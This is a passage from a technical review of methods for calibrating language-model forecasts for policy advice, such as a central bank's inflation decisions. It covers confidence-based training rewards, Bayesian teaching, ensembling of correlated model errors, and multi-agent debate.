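| The same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the second row, accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 on both sets of tests, as one would expect from a model that always claims to be certain. Adding the Brier penalty removed nearly all of the calibration error on the trivia questions and lowered accuracy by about one point.

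The experiment also separates the effect of training from that of prompting. When Damani and colleagues asked the model from the second row to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on the trivia questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. Asking a model to think carefully does much less than training it with a reward that depends on its stated confidence, which fits the weak results of prompts in forecasting.

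Two problems remain for a policy adviser. On unfamiliar questions the calibration error was still 0.21, more than the gap between the excess-demand forecast of 0.8 and the weighted average of 0.64. The training also still rewards a single answer, so the ideal adviser under this scheme would say "excess demand, 50%" without telling the bank which explanations make up the other 50%.

### Rewarding several answers at once

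*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to sets of answers. The model reasons once, lists a fixed number of different answers and attaches a confidence to each. Its reward is the number of right answers in the set minus the average Brier score of the confidences.

In one of their examples, a patient is coughing blood and has a fever. The model lists tuberculosis at 0.4, pneumonia at 0.3 and bronchitis at 0.3. If pneumonia is the only right answer, the reward is

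1 − (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.3²) / 3 = 0.75

A model that lists the same diseases at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 earns

1 − (0.9² + 0.95² + 0.05²) / 3 = 0.43

The confident model scores higher when tuberculosis is the right diagnosis, 0.995 against 0.82. But if the original probabilities are correct, tuberculosis is right in only 40% of such cases, and over many patients the cautious model averages 0.780 and the confident one 0.655. Both get full credit for including the right disease, so the difference comes entirely from how they spread their confidence.

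The main test used 25,000 short patient descriptions. The answer key for each one lists the conditions that are plausible given the symptoms, so several answers can be right. High confidence in a disease therefore means that it belongs on the list, not that the patient has it. For comparison, the researchers also trained single-answer models and ran them three times on each case.

| Training | Right answers per set of three | First answer right | Tokens used |
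|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| One answer, with confidence | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1,378 |
| Three answers, with confidence | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |

The models trained on sets found more of the plausible diseases and used at most about half as much text, but their first answer was right less often. The less accurate first answer matters if an official reads nothing else, but it matters less to a bank that averages over all the explanations, because their order doesn't affect the average.

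When Puri and colleagues prompted the single-answer model in the first row for three answers, without training it on sets, it found 0.67 right answers per set, and its first answer was right 42% of the time. It lost as much first-answer accuracy as the model trained on sets, but its gain in right answers per set was less than a third as large. In a programming test, however, training on sets raised both the number of right answers and the accuracy of the first one, which went from 29% to 49% with correctness-only rewards.

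The single-answer models had largely stopped producing alternatives. Out of 30 diagnoses for the same patient, the model trained only on correctness gave about four different ones on average, while the one trained on sets gave about eight. Asking a single-answer model the same question many times and counting its different answers would therefore underestimate its uncertainty.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, showed that training can widen this spread directly. They trained 12 models to produce random numbers from stated distributions, such as a bell curve with a given mean and width. On kinds of distribution that weren't in the training data, the models' typical error fell to between a half and a quarter of what it had been. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random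 city, though some got worse at arithmetic. This training could help a model name excess demand in half of its runs if 0.5 is the right weight, but the weight has to be established some other way first.

Adding confidences to the reward improved calibration in all three subjects that Puri and colleagues tested. The table gives the calibration error of the first answer.

| Training | Diagnosis | Trivia with missing facts | Programming |
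|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, with confidence | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with confidence | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The trivia result shows a weakness that would matter in policy. Each question had one right answer, and because so many facts were missing, the model's three answers included it only 27% of the time. The confidences should therefore have added up to about 0.27 on average, but the model strongly tended to make them add up to 1. The rules allowed a smaller total, which would have scored better, but the model didn't learn this during training.

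An adviser with this habit would divide all its probability among the explanations it listed. A bank could require a line for "none of these", but the trivia result suggests that developers would have to train the model to use it.

### Learning from a teacher that is unsure

Developers can train a model to imitate a good reasoner's answers instead of scoring the model's own. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a simulated traveller who has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted.

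Suppose the traveller picks the cheapest flight, which is also the slowest. He may want to save money, or he may like long flights, as a few unusual travellers in the simulation do. Both explanations fit the choice, but they predict different choices when a cheap, short flight comes up. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program to assign a probability to each and update them all by Bayes' theorem after every round. Each set is an account of what causes the traveller's choices, so this is a small version of holding rival causal models.

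Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models did badly, often falling back on simple rules such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Such a rule resembles what Chamberlin called a ruling theory. Most of the models improved little after the first round, even when the traveller's later choices contradicted them.

Qiu and colleagues then trained some small models to imitate an assistant that always recommended the flight the traveller wanted, and others to imitate the Bayesian program, which was often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The figures are for Gemma 2 9B after five rounds, when random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

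| | Right recommendations |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37% |
| Trained on the right answers | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 76% |
| The Bayesian program itself | 81% |

Two other small models showed the same pattern. Human volunteers, who worked with a smaller selection of travellers, got 47%.

The Bayesian program is a better teacher than the perfect assistant, even though it makes mistakes, because its guesses depend only on what the traveller has done so far. The perfect assistant's first recommendation depends on preferences the model cannot know, so copying it teaches the model to be certain without evidence. For a policy adviser, this suggests training on the advice that the evidence justified at the time, even where it turned out badly, rather than on advice rewritten with hindsight.

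The training also helped with hotel recommendations and with shopping for real products online, a task too complicated for an exact Bayesian program. Both tasks still involve working out what one customer wants, so these results are little evidence of whether the training would transfer to a subject with quite different causes.

A model could learn to make recommendations that look Bayesian without weighing different possibilities. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines both the choices and the internal activity of the models from the flight experiment. The model trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program's choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. The researchers could also read approximate probabilities for the traveller's preferences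 from the models' internal activity, more accurately in the model trained on the program's guesses.

They then altered this activity, in effect making the model believe that the traveller cared about, say, price. If the model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the new belief implies a different flight and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on guesses behaved correctly in 77% of cases, and the model trained on right answers did so in 52%, which is close to chance. These figures give equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't.

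The researchers also fed each model's internal probabilities into the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on guesses, this raised agreement with the Bayesian program by only about 2 points, so the model was already using nearly all the information in its probabilities. The other model gained 9 points, so its probabilities contained information about the traveller that it wasn't using.

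A language model may describe three explanations, weight them and then state a forecast unrelated to them. In at least one narrow task, training on a Bayesian teacher's guesses connected models' beliefs to their advice, but the connection was incomplete and the models were small. Nobody has run the same test on written explanations of a policy problem.

### Invented cases with known probabilities

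The flight experiment needed a hand-built Bayesian program, and nobody can write one for every subject. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, automated the work in four steps:

1. A language model invents a situation and some questions about it.
2. It writes a program that specifies the hidden factors, how likely each value is, and how they produce what an observer sees.
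3. The program calculates the probability of every possible answer, given the observations.
4. The researchers train another model to reproduce those probabilities.

In one type of case, an athlete loses a match after winning most earlier ones. The athlete may be weaker than the record suggests, or may have had a bad day. The first explanation predicts a closer rematch than the second, and the program calculates the probability of each level of strength. The full collection contains nearly 15,000 situations from sport, health care and everyday life, with about 60,000 questions.

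Training on these cases reduced the errors of two small models on new patterns of evidence. A model trained only on sport also improved on health care. Ability in other areas doesn't seem to provide this skill automatically. On the sports problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro had larger errors than the untrained Llama 3 8B, a far less capable model.

Training on the whole range of probabilities worked better than training on the average alone. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it cut Llama's calibration error from 0.28 to 0.11, while training on the average cut it to 0.22. But a much simpler method worked as well without any of this training. It makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme with one formula, set using questions with known answers, and it cut the error to 0.10. Combining the formula with full-range training gave 0.07. Much of what the model learned from training, at least on this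 exam, was to be less confident overall.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on the flight task. Llama became less confident in its recommendations and its calibration error fell from 0.47 to 0.22, but its accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%.

Another limit of the method for rival causal models is that each invented situation comes with one program, and so with one account of how causes produce effects. The uncertainty is about hidden quantities within that account, such as an athlete's strength. In the bank's case, the model learns to estimate how strong demand is while taking as given how demand affects prices.

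*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) describes a system that supplies the missing level. A user describes a problem in ordinary words, and a language model writes many different formal models of it. Software then fits each model to the data and takes a weighted average of the results. This is the bank's calculation, except that the language model supplies the list of models. Domke's method doesn't train the language model, but developers could use its averages as training targets in place of the results from a single program.

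### Real hypotheses and real evidence

After measuring how leading models judge biological hypotheses, Igoe and colleagues trained a model to judge them better. They assembled 96,000 training cases from real experiments, divided equally among three fields: the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. They gave the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results of related experiments and trained it using a proper scoring rule applied to the probability it assigned.

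The best version had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with about 0.25 for the leading commercial models. It ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time, compared with about 75% for those models. The other versions were worse at ranking hypotheses, but their probabilities were better calibrated.

Training also reduced overreaction to evidence. Before training, the model that answered without written reasoning changed its log-odds about eight times as much as the evidence justified. After reinforcement learning with the Brier score, its changes were only slightly too large. But the version with the best overall score still changed its log-odds more than twice as much as it should have. An adviser can therefore forecast well overall and still overreact to new evidence, so a bank should test the two separately.

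To find out whether the skill would carry over, the researchers trained a model on two of the fields and tested it on the third. It achieved 70% of the performance of a model trained on all three when the new field was drug effects, but only 26% when it was genetic variants. Its probabilities were still on roughly the right scale in the new field, but it lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones.

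The balanced data may partly explain even the transfer of calibration. Half of the hypotheses were true in every field, so a model that had learned to centre its probabilities on 50% would look well calibrated in all three.

In another test, the model had to choose which of 16 experiments to look at next. When asked directly, the trained model chose no better than other models. The researchers then used a program to calculate, from the trained model's probabilities, how much each experiment was expected to reduce uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way was about two and a half times as informative as the best choice by a model that had only been prompted. A central bank deciding whether to study service prices or wage settlements first could divide the work the same way, with the model estimating what each study might find and software calculating which would be more informative.

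### Training for one doctrine

Some designers want a model to follow established doctrine instead of weighing rival explanations. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) proposes such a model for military planning, based mostly on the doctrine of the United States and its NATO allies. During training, software converts the model's output and the key principles of doctrine into lists of numbers, and the model receives a larger penalty the further apart those lists are.

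An army has good reasons to want a model that follows doctrine. Units that plan by the same principles can work together, and a plan that breaks the laws of armed conflict is unacceptable whatever its predicted outcome. But agreement with doctrine is different from accuracy. Imanov and colleagues report that removing the component that enforces doctrine lowered the model's consistency score by 12.9 points but its forecasting accuracy by only 0.8 points, which is one decision in a test of 127 past decisions.

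The test also cannot show that the component helps with forecasting at all. The decisions date from 1945 to 2020, and the training material includes histories of the same period, so the model may have recalled the outcomes instead of forecasting them. Two other figures are hard to reconcile, because the training data contain 2 billion tokens but the model is supposed to have processed 2.048 trillion, which would take about a thousand passes through the data. The system is safer to treat as a proposal than as evidence of what such training achieves.

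About 89% of the doctrine in the training data is Western, and Imanov and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce poor strategies against other opponents. Suppose an adversary moves troops to a border. Under Western doctrine, the move may look like preparation for an attack, while under the adversary's own doctrine it is a way to gain leverage in talks. Penalizing a model whenever it departs from Western doctrine discourages it from giving the second explanation, even when it is correct. A planning staff could avoid this by applying the doctrinal penalty only to the plans a model writes and using a proper scoring rule for its forecasts.

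### What policy questions can't supply

All the successful methods need many cases with known answers. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions, and Puri and colleagues used 25,000 patients. A central bank that makes one interest-rate decision each quarter would need 5,000 years to produce 20,000 outcomes. A hundred central banks would need 50 years. Their outcomes would also be far from independent, since one jump in oil prices affects them all.

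Developers can train on other forecasts in the meantime, as *AlphaBet* does, because questions about elections, prices and court rulings can be scored quickly. But these questions are about what will happen, and an adviser also has to say what would happen under each option.

Nobody observes what would have happened under the option the bank rejected. This halves the data and can also bias what remains. Suppose the economy is overheating half the time and calm the other half. A rate rise always adds 20 percentage points to the chance of low inflation, but banks mostly raise rates when the economy is overheating.

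| Economy | Chance of low inflation with a rise | Without a rise | How often banks raise rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 0.5 | 0.3 | 80% |
| Calm | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20% |

Inflation ended up low in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the cases in which banks raised rates, and in 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62% of the others. Without data on which state the economy was in, the model earns the highest Brier reward by forecasting exactly these two numbers. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but they would imply that raising rates makes low inflation less likely. More cases of the same kind would only reinforce that conclusion. To avoid this, developers would have to give the model everything the banks knew when they decided, or find cases where something close to chance determined the decision.

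Rewarding a set of explanations poses a different problem, because someone has to decide which explanation was right. A hospital can compile a list of plausible diseases, but economists still disagree about what caused inflation episodes that ended long ago. If developers used the majority view as the answer key, the model would learn to predict what most economists believe, and its confidence in an explanation would reflect how many of them accept it.

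Developers could avoid the dispute by scoring only the forecast, but that would give the model no reason to keep the rival explanations or to base its forecast on the ones it writes down. A forecast of 0.64 earns the same reward whether it comes from three weighted causal models or a single hunch.

Scoring the model again after each piece of news would help a little. For the bank's adviser, the news about energy prices lowered the three-model forecast from 0.64 to 0.55. An adviser with only the hunch has no particular reason to change its forecast. If 0.55 is right, staying at 0.64 worsens its expected Brier score by about 0.008, which gives it a small incentive to keep track of the alternatives. Asking for forecasts of wages, service prices and energy prices as well would strengthen the incentive, because the rival models disagree about those too.

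### Economies built for practice

Simulated worlds could remove most of these obstacles. A developer can write programs that simulate many small economies, some driven by excess demand, some by supply shocks and some by expectations. Each program can run from the same starting point with and without a rate rise. In the example above, the simulation would show the true average chances of low inflation, 0.7 with a rise and 0.5 without one, because every economy would run under both options, whatever its state.

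The adviser in training would see only the kind of data that a central bank sees. It would have to give each explanation a weight and predict the outcome of each option under each explanation. Since the developer knows which program produced the data, software could score all these numbers with a proper scoring rule. The studies by Puri and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues contain most of the necessary parts, but neither combines them for a policy problem.

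However, the developer's choices would become the adviser's assumptions. If half of the practice economies suffer from excess demand, the adviser will learn to start with a weight of 0.5 on excess demand. If none of them includes the channel through which higher interest payments increase spending, the adviser will learn to give that channel no weight. A language model that writes the programs would fill them with the theories most common in its training data. The adviser's scores in the simulation would not reveal these errors, because its weights would be well calibrated to the practice economies.

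The results on transfer are another reason for modest expectations. The models trained on invented situations and on biological hypotheses kept a better sense of scale in new subjects, but much of their discernment did not carry over. Training on practice economies might likewise teach an adviser to list rival explanations, state what each predicts, and adjust its confidence by the right amount when evidence arrives. The adviser would still have to learn from another source which explanation fits a particular country in a particular year.

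A developer could test this fairly easily by leaving one kind of economy out of the training. If the adviser is then given data from that economy and still divides all its probability among the explanations it was trained on, it has only learned the simulator's list of explanations. If it shifts probability to "none of these", the developer could next have it forecast real events before anyone knows the outcomes, and compare its accuracy with that of the same model without the extra training.

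## Does combining several models correct their errors?

The average of several language models' forecasts is better than a typical model's forecast. It is often no better than the best model's forecast, and the gain shrinks when the models make the same mistakes, as models from different developers often do. An average also doesn't show which explanation led to which forecast, and a policymaker needs that information to know when the advice should change.

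### Why averaging helps and where it stops

Suppose n forecasters are right on average, but each one's errors have a variance of σ², and r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. To get the variance of their average, add up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², then divide by n². The result is

σ²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If the forecasters' errors are independent, their correlation r is zero and averaging ten forecasters removes 90% of the variance. If r is 0.6, averaging ten removes only 36%, because 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the variance remains. Adding more forecasters shrinks only the 0.04. Dividing 1 by 0.64 gives the number of independent forecasters who would do equally well, about 1.6.

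Epidemiologists face the same limit. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a study of forecasts from the US government's COVID-19 Forecast Hub, considers 28 forecasting models that each have an error 5% below that of a naive forecast. By the formula, averaging them would cut the error to about 18% of the naive forecast's if their errors were independent, but only to about 74% if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. (These figures use the square root of the bracket, because they measure typical errors and not variances.)

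The formula also assumes that the forecasters share no bias. If they all overestimate the chance of change by ten points, their average is also ten points too high.

For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If one adviser gives an event a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.6, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.10. The average forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower than that mean but higher than the better adviser's error. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate. If the second adviser's forecast is 0.2 instead, the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.09, but the average forecast falls to 0.5 and its squared error rises to 0.25.

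### From the silicon crowd to forecasting tournaments

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of combining forecasts from several language models. Twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that began in October 2023. The median of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the human crowd, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

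GPT-4 alone scored 0.15. Nobody could be sure beforehand that it would do best, so combining several models was a reasonable precaution, but the weaker models appear to have made the combined forecasts less accurate than GPT-4's own. The models also tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", with forecasts averaging 57% when only 45% of the events happened. Combining forecasts can't remove a bias that most of them share.

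In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their own. Both models became more accurate, but simply averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did slightly better than the model's revision (0.13 against 0.14 for GPT-4, and 0.14 against 0.15 for Claude 2).

Combining forecasts is now standard practice. In a survey after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament for bots, 86% of the winners said they did it, though this figure doesn't measure how much combining helps.

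*AIA Forecaster* (2025) measures the gain for one system, which searches for news and forecasts each question ten times. On past questions from ForecastBench, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1199 and the average of the ten runs scored 0.1140. The developers also tried using a language model to combine the runs. When it had to pick the best of the ten forecasts, it scored 0.1191, hardly better than picking at random. When it read all ten and wrote a new forecast, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average. It beat the average only when it could search for facts to settle disagreements between runs, scoring 0.1125.

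### Correcting the average afterwards

Some developers then push the average away from 50%. In *AIA Forecaster*, the system multiplies the logarithm of the odds by the square root of three, which would turn a forecast of 64% into 73%. This lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about as much as the averaging had.

The correction makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each has a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each estimates 67%, so their average is also 67%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify 80%.

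That argument doesn't apply to the bank's three explanations, because the adviser judges them all on the same evidence. If the weights and predictions are right, 0.64 is already the right probability, and moving it to 0.73 would worsen the expected Brier score by about 0.008.

The correction can make even ordinary forecasts less accurate. Metaculus found that a correction fitted to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same square-root-of-three correction made another system's average forecasts worse, raising the score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A bank would need a record of its own adviser's forecasts to know whether, and in which direction, to correct them.

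### How alike are the models' mistakes?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and Spiro concludes that they act as "a single oracle with noise".

Part of that correlation comes from chance in the events. Suppose several advisers make independent errors in judgment, so that their forecasts scatter around the right probability of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Spiro measures error as the gap between forecast and outcome. By that measure, any two advisers' errors would still have a correlation of 0.91, because all the advisers face the same outcome. Averaging ten of their forecasts would reduce the expected Brier score by only 8%, but that is 90%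 of the reduction that perfect judgment would achieve.

Chance can't explain everything Spiro found, though. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 points. On questions whose answers they probably hadn't seen in training, their Brier scores were also more than twice the human crowd's. The crowd had access to news that the models lacked, which may explain some of the models' shared error.

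Questions with fixed numerical answers avoid the problem of chance. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 openly available models on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities, and measured the errors in powers of ten. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two runs of the same model and 0.59 for runs of different models. Thirty runs of one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty runs with the correlation found between models would be equivalent to about 1.7. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of the error shared by a model's runs. Most of the models were small, and all ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may differ for leading systems.

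*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. People would probably exceed 33% too, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. On policy questions, though, Gürdal and Torul found that models agreed with one another far more often than economists did.

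A bank that wants rival explanations also needs varied ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. Answers from different models scored 71% to 82% on average on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request score 70% to 72% even when their ideas clearly differ. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this. Neither team measured how similar people's answers are, so the two studies can't show that models are less varied than people.

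Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. The answers contained 36 other comparisons, but 26 of those appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. If explanations of inflation follow the same pattern, asking more models for one explanation each will mostly repeat the most common one. Asking each model for a list should produce more rival explanations.

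### Repeated runs, different developers and assigned roles

Running one model many times is the simplest way to get several forecasts. In the Fermi test, combining thirty runs typically gave an error 1.7% lower than a single run's, and 5.4% lower at most. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the runs had been independent and unbiased on each question. Making the output more random changed the error by about 1% at most. Combining ten runs in *AIA Forecaster* improved the Brier score by about 5%, perhaps because runs that search for news can find different material.

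Combining models from different developers can reduce error further. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams that used only one of them. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best team using just one of its models. A mixture is useful mainly when nobody knows which model is best, or when the candidates are about equally good.

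In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic studied stronger models that were about equally good. They gave five models the same research on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, then scored every possible combination of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. On their scale, always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

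The best team had two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third best by itself, but excluding it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, more than excluding any other member. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best team and to measure its score, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new questions.

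A weighted average can use differences between models that a plain average may waste. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on prediction-market questions without letting them search for news. On 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended, the plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A statistical method that learned a weight for each model from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', whether or not those models were accurate.

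Always forecasting 50%, which requires no model, would have achieved 0.063 of that 0.072 improvement. But the weighted forecast contained some information about which statements were true. Given one true and one false statement, it gave the true one a higher probability 63% of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance.

The learned weights are also hard to turn into advice. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven found that a formula based only on Gemini Pro's forecast minus Claude Haiku's scored 0.243. A bank could use such a formula to get a forecast, but it couldn't explain to its committee why a lower probability of falling inflation from Claude Haiku should raise the combined probability.

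A third way to create variety is to assign each run a role, such as a monetarist or a specialist in energy markets. There is only weak evidence that varying the prompts helps. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the members of a team different prompts and saw a small improvement, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. In two small, informal tests, Metaculus found little or no benefit from combining different personalities in a forecasting bot.

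A role isn't necessarily a causal model, though. An advisor told to act as a cautious central banker can still explain everything by excess demand, only in more careful language. It has to use a particular explanation if it is told to assume that scarce energy is driving up prices and to forecast what a rate rise would then do. Naming a school of thought, such as monetarism, falls somewhere in between, because the advisor may repeat what monetarists usually say without working out what their theory predicts in this case.

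### What the average hides

Two panels can both give the bank a prediction of 0.64. On the first, the three explanations give predictions of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, with the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On the second, every adviser accepts the excess-demand explanation. Their predictions of 0.74, 0.64 and 0.54 differ only because they disagree about how strongly spending responds to interest rates.

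When the news about energy and service prices arrives, the first panel lowers its forecast to 0.55, as before, but the second panel has no other explanation to move weight to. If the bank has seen only the two averages, it can't tell the panels apart and has no reason to watch service prices.

Runs that give the same probability can also differ in their reasoning. One run might give 0.6 because it treats expectations as unsettled, and another because it treats demand as only slightly too strong. If the bank asked about a public promise to keep inflation low, the first run might predict a large effect and the second almost none. Aitchison and colleagues note that their own measure of similarity compares only probabilities, which may rest on different reasoning.

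A plain average also sets the model weights by accident. If eight of ten runs reason from excess demand and one from each of the other explanations, the average is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.74

Excess demand now has a weight of 0.8 because it appears most often in the language model's output. That frequency may reflect how common the explanation is in the training text, or training that rewards the most likely answer, rather than the evidence about this episode of inflation.

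### Keeping the explanations apart

A bank could still use averaging to reduce random error without mixing the explanations:

1. It asks models from several developers for lists of explanations, merges the duplicates, lets its own economists add to the list, and includes "none of these".
2. For each explanation, it tells several runs to assume that the explanation is true and to forecast inflation with and without a rate rise.
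3. It averages the forecasts within each explanation. If five runs that assume a supply shock say 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, the forecast for that explanation is 0.40.
4. In separate runs, it shows models all the explanations side by side with the evidence, and asks for a weight for each. For "none of these", it uses the past frequency of low inflation as the forecast.
5. A program calculates the weighted average and reports it next to the weights, the separate forecasts and the evidence that would change the weights.

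When news arrives, the bank can revise the weights and see why the advice changed. It can also tell whether runs differ on the cause of inflation or only on the size of an effect.

Researchers have tested or proposed parts of this. The searching version in *AIA Forecaster* uses disagreements between forecasts to decide what to look up, and replaces their average only when it has high confidence in the new forecast. But these can be disagreements over things like how often similar events have happened, and the system doesn't assign a causal model to each run. It scored 0.1125 against 0.1140 for the plain average, a small improvement (lower is better). Domke's system has a language model write many formal models of a problem and keeps them separate until it averages their results, but it needs data that software can fit each model to.

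*ForecastAgentSearch* (Cai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for geopolitical questions that would choose a small group of expert agents, models set up with particular specialities, based on their relevance, past reliability, cost and how well they complement one another. When the agents disagreed, a coordinator would compare their evidence instead of just averaging their forecasts. The paper describes the design and how to evaluate it, but reports no results. Choosing agents by speciality also wouldn't guarantee rival explanations, because an expert on oil markets and an expert on Israeli politics may both assume that a military build-up commits a government to war.

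The weights would probably be the least reliable part of the bank's design. If most models favour excess demand because they learned from similar texts, averaging their weights will preserve that preference. If the bank states the weights, its economists can at least challenge them and calculate how much the forecast would change with the weights they prefer.

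## Does debate between models improve advice?

When several language models debate to reach a joint answer, most of the improvement comes from choosing the most common answer, which doesn't require debate. Debate adds more when the models start from different answers or can check one another's reasoning. People judge factual claims more accurately after hearing two models argue assigned sides than after hearing one AI adviser that is wrong half the time. Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with a right answer, though, and a two-sided debate can't easily represent a dispute among three explanations.

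Researchers use "debate" for two procedures. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model, called agents, read one another's answers and revise their own before a program takes a final answer. In debate before a judge, two models defend opposite answers, and a person or a third model decides between them. Both involve separate models or runs, unlike the debates that a single model simulated inside one prompt, which barely changed forecasts.

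### Five agents and a vote

A typical multi-agent debate has four steps:

1. Each of five agents, usually copies of the same model, answers the question alone.
2. Every agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, then revises its own answer. All the agents revise at the same time.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A program takes the most common final answer.

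Agents in a debate each answer once before they start arguing, so researchers can test whether the debate improves on a vote among those first answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) did this with seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was right 72.1% of the time on average. A vote among five first answers was right 76.9% of the time, and the best form of debate, which had two rounds, 73.8%. Extending that debate to five rounds lowered the figure to 70.5%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the single agent scored 62.0%, the vote 72.4% and the best debate 69.9%.

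Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model of debate. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five agents discuss the cause of the central bank's inflation. Each starts with counts of 5 for excess demand, 3 for the supply shock and 2 for expectations, and the supply shock happens to be the true cause. Each agent names it with probability 0.3, so on average 1.5 of the five do. The expected share of the supply shock after one round is

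(3 + 1.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.30

which is where it started. A particular debate can still move. If only one agent names the supply shock, its share falls to 4/15, or 0.27, and if three do, it rises to 6/15, or 0.40. The share falls in about 53% of first rounds and rises in 47%, but the rises are slightly larger, so the two balance. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

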